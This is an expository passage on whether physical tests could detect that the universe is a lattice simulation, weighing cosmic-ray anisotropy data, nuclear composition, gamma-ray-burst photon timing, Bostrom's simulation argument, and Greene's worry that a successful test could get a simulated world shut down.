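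They measured the strength of every multipole up to ℓ=20, raising the energy threshold in steps, and compared the results with simulated skies that had no pattern. The quadrupole was the most significant, at 4.2 standard deviations for energies above 41 EeV. Testing so many multipoles and thresholds made a large value likely to appear by chance, and correcting for this lowers the significance to 2.1 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. A cubic lattice could not produce a quadrupole. An earlier stage of the same study found a hint of one along the supergalactic plane, the flattened region that contains many nearby galaxies, so an uneven distribution of sources is a more natural explanation. The ℓ=4 component was less significant than the quadrupole.

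Auger's analysis of 19 years of data covered 20 multipoles in four energy ranges. Apart from the dipole, only ℓ=8 (at 16 to 32 EeV) and ℓ=17 (at 4 to 8 EeV) exceeded the range expected from 99% of random skies. A cubic pattern can include an ℓ=8 component, but the chance of a fluctuation that large appearing somewhere among the 80 measurements is 26.5%. The corresponding chance for the ℓ=17 result is 3.3%.

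A newer method looks for the single strongest excess at any angular size. Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales in the arrival directions*, applied it to Auger data and found a dipole of 6.7% between 8 and 16 EeV, with a chance probability of about 10^-10. Above 40 EeV, the strongest feature is a patch about 14° in radius near the radio galaxy Centaurus A, with a chance probability of 2.4 × 10^-4. Both features seem to be present in the data above 32 EeV, and simulations gave no sign that one was a by-product of the other. A cubic pattern would require an equally strong excess in the opposite direction and others at the remaining corners of the cube, so a single patch does not suggest one.

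None of these analyses tests specifically for a cubic pattern. The strength of ℓ=4 is an average over nine coefficients, and it is the same for a cube as for many other patterns of similar angular scale. A dedicated search would fix the cubic shape and vary only its strength and three orientation angles. It should be more sensitive than the general search, because most random fluctuations in the nine coefficients do not resemble a cube. Auger alone cannot do this well, because it sees only part of the sky and so cannot cleanly separate the individual coefficients beyond the quadrupole. The combined full-sky data could support such a search. The data so far show no sign of a cubic pattern, but the published limits are weaker than the data would allow.

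### Nuclei instead of protons

A weakness of the 10^11 GeV limit is that it treats the proton as an elementary particle. The lattice caps the energy of each elementary particle, but a composite object can have more energy than the cap. A tennis ball moving at 85 km/h has a kinetic energy of about 16 joules, or 10^20 eV, as much as one of the most energetic cosmic rays. This does not imply a lattice finer than 10^-12 fm, because the ball's energy is spread over an enormous number of particles, each far below the cap. Beane, Davoudi and Savage noted that the proton is composite and that its dispersion relation would emerge from the quarks and gluons inside it, but they used the elementary formula as a simplification.

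This matters more now because most of the highest-energy cosmic rays do not seem to be protons. A cosmic ray that hits the atmosphere sets off a shower of secondary particles. A nucleus of A nucleons (protons and neutrons) behaves roughly like A separate particles with 1/A of the energy each, so its shower reaches its maximum higher in the atmosphere than that of a proton with the same total energy. Auger's telescopes have measured the depth of this maximum for 17 years. According to the Pierre Auger Collaboration in *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (2026), the average mass of the cosmic rays rises with energy above about 2.5 × 10^18 eV, which is strong evidence against the old assumption that protons dominate.

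At the energies that matter most here, the evidence on composition is indirect. *Insights on the mass composition of ultrahigh-energy cosmic rays from small-scale anisotropy* (2026) notes that neither observatory has used shower depths to report a composition above 100 EeV. It also finds that even nuclei as heavy as uranium could explain why Auger's events do not cluster in pairs, if there are enough sources. According to *Source models of ultrahigh-energy cosmic rays*, the lack of clustering above 100 EeV also suggests heavy nuclei, since magnetic fields scatter them more than light ones. In the source model that best fits Auger's data, the average energy per unit of charge at 100 EeV is about 8 EeV, which implies a charge of about 12, like that of magnesium.

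A nucleus divides its energy among its nucleons. A proton at 10^20 eV has 10^11 GeV, but at the same total energy each nucleon has only about 4 × 10^9 GeV in a magnesium nucleus, 1.8 × 10^9 GeV in iron and 4 × 10^8 GeV in uranium. The quarks and gluons in each nucleon then divide its share, which might reduce the energy per particle by another factor of five to ten. So if the highest-energy particles are medium-mass or heavy nuclei, the cosmic-ray limit falls from 10^11 GeV to roughly 10^8 to 10^9 GeV, no better than the limit from the fine-structure constant. One confirmed proton at 10^20 eV would reverse most of this reduction, but not the part due to quarks and gluons.

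The cubic pattern would also be weaker if the cosmic rays are iron nuclei. Suppose that 1/b is exactly 10^11 GeV, the case in which the 2012 proposal predicts a strong pattern for protons. A nucleon inside an iron nucleus of 10^20 eV then has bp of about 0.02. If the threshold formula is used as a guide, the nucleon's behaviour would vary with direction by only about 0.01%. A smooth sky is therefore weak evidence against a lattice of that spacing if the particles are iron.

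Magnetic fields bend the path of a nucleus in proportion to its charge, by a few degrees for a proton of 10^20 eV in our galaxy and by tens of degrees for a nucleus with a charge of 12. The ℓ=4 pattern has features about 45° across, so bending by tens of degrees would blur any pattern that built up through energy losses on the way here. It would have less effect on a pattern caused by the cap itself, because a magnetic field turns a particle without changing its energy and so cannot give it a momentum that the lattice forbids at that energy. Deflection can also create a false signal, since the galactic field can turn a pure dipole into a dipole plus higher multipoles, according to Auger's analysis. A convincing detection would need the specific shape of a cube, not just some power at ℓ=4.

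Beane, Davoudi and Savage also considered whether particle reactions could provide a better test. If protons had a higher top speed than light, fast ones would radiate photons in empty space and lose their energy. The survival of cosmic rays rules out a difference larger than about one part in 10^23. On the lattice, however, a particle's speed depends on its momentum, and their numerical search found no case in which a proton could radiate this way. They found that photons could decay into an electron and a positron, but only at energies comparable to 1/b.

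### Photons from a gamma-ray burst

Light avoids both of the difficulties with nuclei, since photons are elementary and magnetic fields do not bend their paths. At energies well below the cap, the dispersion relation for a massless boson reduces to

E² ≈ k² × [1 − (bk)²/12 × (1 + n_x⁴ + n_y⁴ + n_z⁴)]

High-energy photons therefore travel slightly slower than low-energy ones in every direction, and over billions of years this can delay their arrival by seconds.

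On 9 October 2022 light from GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst ever recorded, reached the Earth after a journey of about two billion years. LHAASO, an observatory in the mountains of Sichuan, detected more than 64,000 photons from it at energies between 0.2 and 7 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV). Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, sorted the photons into ten overlapping energy groups and looked for a delay that grew with energy. They found none. They express the result through an energy scale E_QG,2, defined by

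E² = k² × [1 − (E/E_QG,2)²]

for photons that slow down as their energy rises. Their lower limit is 6.9 × 10^11 GeV, at 95% confidence. At that value a 5 TeV photon would arrive about six seconds late. Piran and Ofengeim (2023), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A*, used the public data from the same burst and obtained almost the same limit, about 7.1 × 10^11 GeV.

Comparing the two formulas turns this into a limit on the lattice spacing b. This conversion is a new, unpublished calculation. E_QG,2 equals 2.45/b if the light travelled along a lattice axis and 3/b if it travelled along a cube diagonal. Nobody knows how such a lattice would be oriented, so the lower limit on 1/b is between 2.3 × 10^11 and 2.8 × 10^11 GeV, which puts b below about 9 × 10^-13 fm. This limit is two to three times stronger than the 2012 cosmic-ray limit. If the cosmic rays are heavy nuclei,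 the 2012 limit weakens and the new one is several hundred times stronger.

Xi and Shu (2025) report a seemingly much stronger limit in their reanalysis, *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from GRB 221009A Using the DisCan Method*. Their limit of 10^13 GeV on the same scale would put 1/b above 3 × 10^12 GeV. But for a delay that grows in proportion to energy, their limit of 5.4 × 10^19 GeV is weaker than LHAASO's 10^20 GeV. Both kinds of limit come from the arrival times of the same photons, so they should correspond to similar delays at typical photon energies. LHAASO's two limits do so at about 3 TeV, within the range of the data, but Xi and Shu's do so only at about 1,200 TeV. LHAASO's figure is safer to use until someone explains the mismatch.

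The burst constrains some other models of a digital universe far more tightly. One is the quantum cellular automaton, a quantum relative of Fredkin's grid of cells. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (2025) examines a version in which the change in the speed of light is proportional to energy rather than its square, so the relevant LHAASO limit is 10^20 GeV, roughly ten times the Planck energy.

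For a lattice like the one in the 2012 proposal, improvement would again weaken the limit, this time the one from the burst. The slowing of light is an error of order b², which simulators could cancel, as lattice physicists often do for gluons. The leading error would then be of order b⁴, and the same burst would require only that 1/b exceed roughly 10^7 GeV. The energy cap would remain, so the cosmic-ray limit would be the stronger of the two, even at the 10^8 to 10^9 GeV that heavy nuclei allow.

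## What a result would say about Bostrom's argument

Beane, Davoudi and Savage test whether a computer is simulating the universe from its fundamental laws, but Bostrom's argument is about ancestor simulations, in which the physics only has to convince the people inside. A universe could be one kind of simulation without being the other, so a result about lattices may have little bearing on Bostrom's three propositions.

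### The detail an ancestor simulation needs

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom called it obviously infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. An ancestor simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form, since people observe only a few of their properties. Objects in inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but the program could fill in microscopic detail when somebody looked through a microscope. Computers are an exception, because they rely on microscopic processes that nobody observes but whose results people can check. The simulation might have to track them down to single logic elements, which Bostrom thought would take little computing power by posthuman standards.

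The simulators would also have enough computing power to follow what every simulated person believes, so they would know when somebody was about to make a delicate observation. If an error still occurred, they could edit the brains of the people who had noticed it, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

Cosmic rays would be easy to handle this way, since Auger's sample above 32 EeV has grown by only about one event every two days. An ancestor simulation could draw each event's energy and direction at random from a suitable distribution and write matching readings into the detectors, without moving a proton across intergalactic space on a grid. The sky would then show whatever pattern the simulators had chosen, and there would be no lattice spacing b to measure.

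In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom makes the same point about the 2012 proposal. He sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use such a crude technique, and calls a uniform grid across the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate". A rough calculation supports him. With b at 10^-12 fm, a grid filling only the Earth has about 10^102 points. One operation at each point, for a single instant, takes as much computing as 10^66 ancestor simulations at Bostrom's highest estimate of 10^36 operations each.

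The weak point is the idea that a simulation could fill in detail only when observers look. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) relays an objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder that nobody has explained what algorithm could identify conscious observers, anticipate what they will look at, and supply the detail without producing an inconsistency they could see. She compares this to climate modelling. Climate models work on a scale of tens of kilometres, but smaller processes affect the large-scale weather, so modellers have to approximate them, and they get this about right only because they can check against real observations.

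Bostrom replies in his FAQ that the simulators would have had ages to perfect their methods, that superintelligent programs could patch up inconsistencies, and that even human brains produce dreams that convince the dreamer. The first two replies assume the ability in dispute. The third is weak because a dreamer does not compare years of detector data with hundreds of colleagues. Aaronson suggests that, given how many experiments we do, by far the most elegant way to simulate our experience would be to simulate the physics of the whole universe. If simulators valued elegance over saving computation, a lattice would again be a real possibility.

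### If the sky stays smooth

Let p be the probability that we live in a simulation, as judged before the search, and v the chance that a simulation would show a visible lattice. Assume that an unsimulated universe never shows one. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

new probability = p × (1 − v) / (1 − p × v)

For p = 50% and v = 1%, this is 0.495/0.995, or 49.7%. Raising v to 10% brings the result down only to 47.4%.

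A starting point near 50% has some support. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that civilisations run simulations with conscious inhabitants, and that none ever do. If the first is true and there are N simulated realities and one real one, the overall probability that we are simulated is ½ × N/(N + 1), which is always below one half. Bostrom (2003) advised dividing belief roughly evenly among his three propositions, which makes p about a third. With v = 1%, a null result then lowers p from 33.3% to 33.1%.

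The value of v is small because a simulation must meet three conditions to count towards it. Suppose that one simulation in ten computes everything from fundamental laws, that half of those use a regular lattice, and that a fifth of those lattices are coarse enough to detect. Then v is 1%. These fractions are guesses, and the last is the hardest to estimate because b has no lower limit. Present data rule out lattices with 1/b below roughly 10^11 GeV. A better experiment could raise that limit, but infinitely many finer lattices would still be possible.

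The null result is more informative about one class of simulation because fine lattices take so much computation. By the 2012 scaling rule, a lattice ten times finer takes a million times as much, so simulators with limited computing power could run far more coarse universes than fine ones. A lattice with 1/b of 1,000 GeV can represent every known particle, since the heaviest, the top quark, has a mass of about 173 GeV. For the same volume, it would take 10^48 times less computation than a lattice at 10^11 GeV. If people could live in such universes, then by Bostrom's way of counting, nearly everybody in a lattice universe could find the lattice with a particle accelerator. We have not found one, which is good evidence that we do not live in a lattice universe run by simulators who save computation. It is hardly any evidence against an ancestor simulation, which takes even less computation.

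The philosopher Preston Greene states the limit on null results more generally in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. If we live in a simulation, all our observations are part of its program, so to show that we don't, someone would have to argue that no program could produce this pattern of observations. In 2017 several news outlets reported that the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin had disproved the simulation hypothesis by showing that ordinary computers cannot quickly simulate certain quantum systems. Greene replies that their result concerns the systems, not our observations of them.

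### Whether simulators can always be found

In *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage argue that if the universe is finite, any simulators have finite resources, so the lattice spacing b must be nonzero and must leave a trace that those inside the simulation can always, in principle, discover.

Each step of the argument has a gap. The premise is that our universe is finite, but the computer would be in the simulators' universe, and Bostrom notes that the physics there may or may not resemble the physics we observe. Even if the simulators' resources are finite, they can reduce the computation by leaving things out instead of using a grid. If they do use a grid, the inhabitants, whose resources are also finite, need particles with energies near 1/b to see the energy cap, and no known process would supply them if 1/b were, say, 10^25 GeV. The argument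 still supports a weaker claim, that a finite computer calculating continuous physics must make some error somewhere. Whether anybody inside the simulation could detect the error depends on its size and on whether the simulators undo the detection.

### If a cubic pattern appeared

A confirmed cubic pattern would be a major discovery in physics, but it would show only that space has a grid. Beane, Davoudi and Savage have conceded that a nonzero lattice spacing would be consistent with a simulation on finite resources but could not by itself prove one. They also note that things other than a grid can break rotational symmetry. A background field that points the same way everywhere would do so, although a single such field picks out one axis, while a cube has three equivalent ones.

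Cubic lattices occur in nature without any programmer, as in a grain of table salt. Space might also have a regular structure of its own, and simple rules on a grid might be natural for a universe as well as convenient for a programmer. Aaronson distinguishes a universe that a computer could simulate from one that somebody does simulate. He compares the first kind to curved spacetime, which physicists accept without supposing that it must curve inside a flat space of higher dimension. Zuse's universe is itself the computer, so it would need no computer outside it.

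Greene argues that abnormal observations would prove the simulation hypothesis, because they would be either accurate observations of a simulated world or illusions created by the program, and in both cases we live in a simulation. But they could also be accurate observations of an unsimulated world with a natural lattice, a possibility Greene overlooks.

How much a cubic pattern should change the probability that we live in a simulation therefore depends on n, the chance that an unsimulated universe would show one. If the prior probability of a simulation, p, is 50% and the chance that a simulation would show the pattern, v, is 1%, then the probability of a simulation after a detection is v/(v + n). That is 91% if n is 0.1%, but still 50% if n is 1%. A low n is defensible, because physicists who expect graininess mostly expect it near the Planck energy, which is a hundred million times higher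 than 10^11 GeV. But no theory lets us calculate n, and v is just as uncertain.

Discovering that the lattice was artificial would support one premise of Bostrom's argument by showing that conscious beings can live in a computation. It would also make his third proposition true of us in the plain sense that we live in a simulation. It would not show that our descendants, or anybody else's, simulate their ancestors, because the simulators might be exploring the string landscape and have no idea that we exist. Conversely, an ancestor simulation could display a cubic pattern because the simulators' own world has a natural lattice and they copied it.

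In his FAQ, Bostrom suggests that more direct evidence is conceivable, such as a window that pops up in front of you and announces that you live in a simulation. He also describes indirect evidence unrelated to the structure of space. If we found that nearly every advanced civilisation destroys itself, his first proposition would become more likely and the other two less likely. If our own civilisation came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the first would become less likely and the other two more likely. We can't learn from measurements of b what fraction of civilisations survive or what fraction care to simulate their past.

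### Other tests and refutations

Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017), in *On testing the simulation theory*, make the opposite assumption, that simulators save computation as a video game does, by drawing a scene only when a player can see it. The computation required then depends on the number of players and how much detail they can observe, and no fixed grid is necessary.

Their tests use the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass through a barrier with two slits and hit a screen. If nothing records which slit each particle went through, the hits form stripes, as waves would. If a detector records it, the stripes disappear. Campbell and colleagues propose saving the slit records on one USB drive and the screen hits on another, repeating this many times, and destroying a random half of the slit drives before anybody looks. They expect stripes wherever the slit record was destroyed.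 Standard quantum mechanics predicts no stripes in either half, because a detector has already registered which slit each particle went through.

Stripes would overturn the usual account of measurement, but they would fit equally well with John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner's old idea that consciousness completes a quantum measurement. That idea requires no simulators. The absence of stripes would rule out only simulators who take this particular shortcut. Campbell and colleagues also treat wave-particle duality as a sign of conflicts that the program could not resolve. Aaronson objects to such claims in general because they treat profound features of reality, such as quantum mechanics, as programming defects.

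Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tries to settle the question without an experiment by calculating the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or the Earth at low resolution. The low-resolution simulation would have just enough detail to reproduce observations of high-energy neutrinos, which can pass through the planet. Storing information takes energy, and Vazza finds the requirements impossible or astronomically large in all three cases if the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours. Just setting up a full-resolution simulation of the Earth would take the energy in all the stars of a typical globular cluster.

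Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in the same journal. As they explain in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that Vazza's conclusions are probably correct but say that Bostrom never proposed any of the three simulations. His argument requires simulating only the inhabitants' experience. Bostrom makes the same objection in his FAQ. According to Edge and Brown, Vazza considers a simulation of experience alone in one paragraph, and asserts that keeping many people's experiments consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating the planet. Hossenfelder raised the same difficulty, and it deserves more than a paragraph from either side. Vazza (2026) stood by the original result in a post on Mastodon, and joked that each side could go on forever accusing the other of missing the point. Vazza's calculation is a more serious problem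 for the 2012 proposal than for Bostrom, because Beane, Davoudi and Savage need simulators who compute the physics in full.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue from logic that the universe cannot be a simulation. They suppose that a final theory of physics consists of a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions from them. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind, if it can express arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues hold that some of these truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Because a simulation follows an algorithm, they conclude that it would miss such facts.

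Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that a computer can run rules without proving everything about them. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to the state of their neighbours. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but a computer can easily work out the next step of any pattern. Gödel's theorem would block a simulation only if computing the next moment of some physical process required solving an undecidable problem like this one, and nobody has found such a process. Redden's reply seems decisive against the argument as it stands.

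### Whether it is safe to look

Greene's main concern is that a successful test could end the world. Researchers might run ancestor simulations to learn what would have happened if history had gone differently, for example to find out what tends to cause a world war. They would need many runs, each resembling an unsimulated history except for the change under study. If the people in one run discovered they were simulated, and this changed the course of events, the run would no longer be useful and the researchers might shut it down.

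Greene compares the search to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. The "boring" result is weak evidence that the gun is empty, and the "shocking" result kills the player. Physicists would not run an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that was unlikely to find anything and might destroy the Earth if it did. Greene denies that this is Pascal's Wager again, because the argument uses no infinite rewards or punishments, only a very bad possible outcome whose probability is not negligible.

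Bostrom agrees that if a test could give clear evidence for or against the simulation hypothesis, we should probably not run it. He doubts that such a test is possible, since the simulators could fake the results. He thinks philosophical arguments like his own carry no such risk, because people in unsimulated worlds would think of them too.

Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues against Greene that simulators who could tell we had found them out would also know about the experiment years in advance, and could fake the data. They would probably have run many other worlds that reached the same stage, and would have planned for it. Other philosophers have replied that the discovery might hardly change ordinary life, since people would still face wars and climate change. The simulators may also wonder whether they are simulated themselves, and if so, they could be most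 interested in watching a world that makes the discovery. On that view, running the test could be as cautious as not running it.

The cosmic-ray search seems a particularly small risk. Observatories collect the data for other reasons, as they would in an unsimulated civilisation, so only the result could make our history diverge from that civilisation's. A cubic pattern could have a natural cause, so physicists would argue about it long before the public was convinced that they were living in a simulation.
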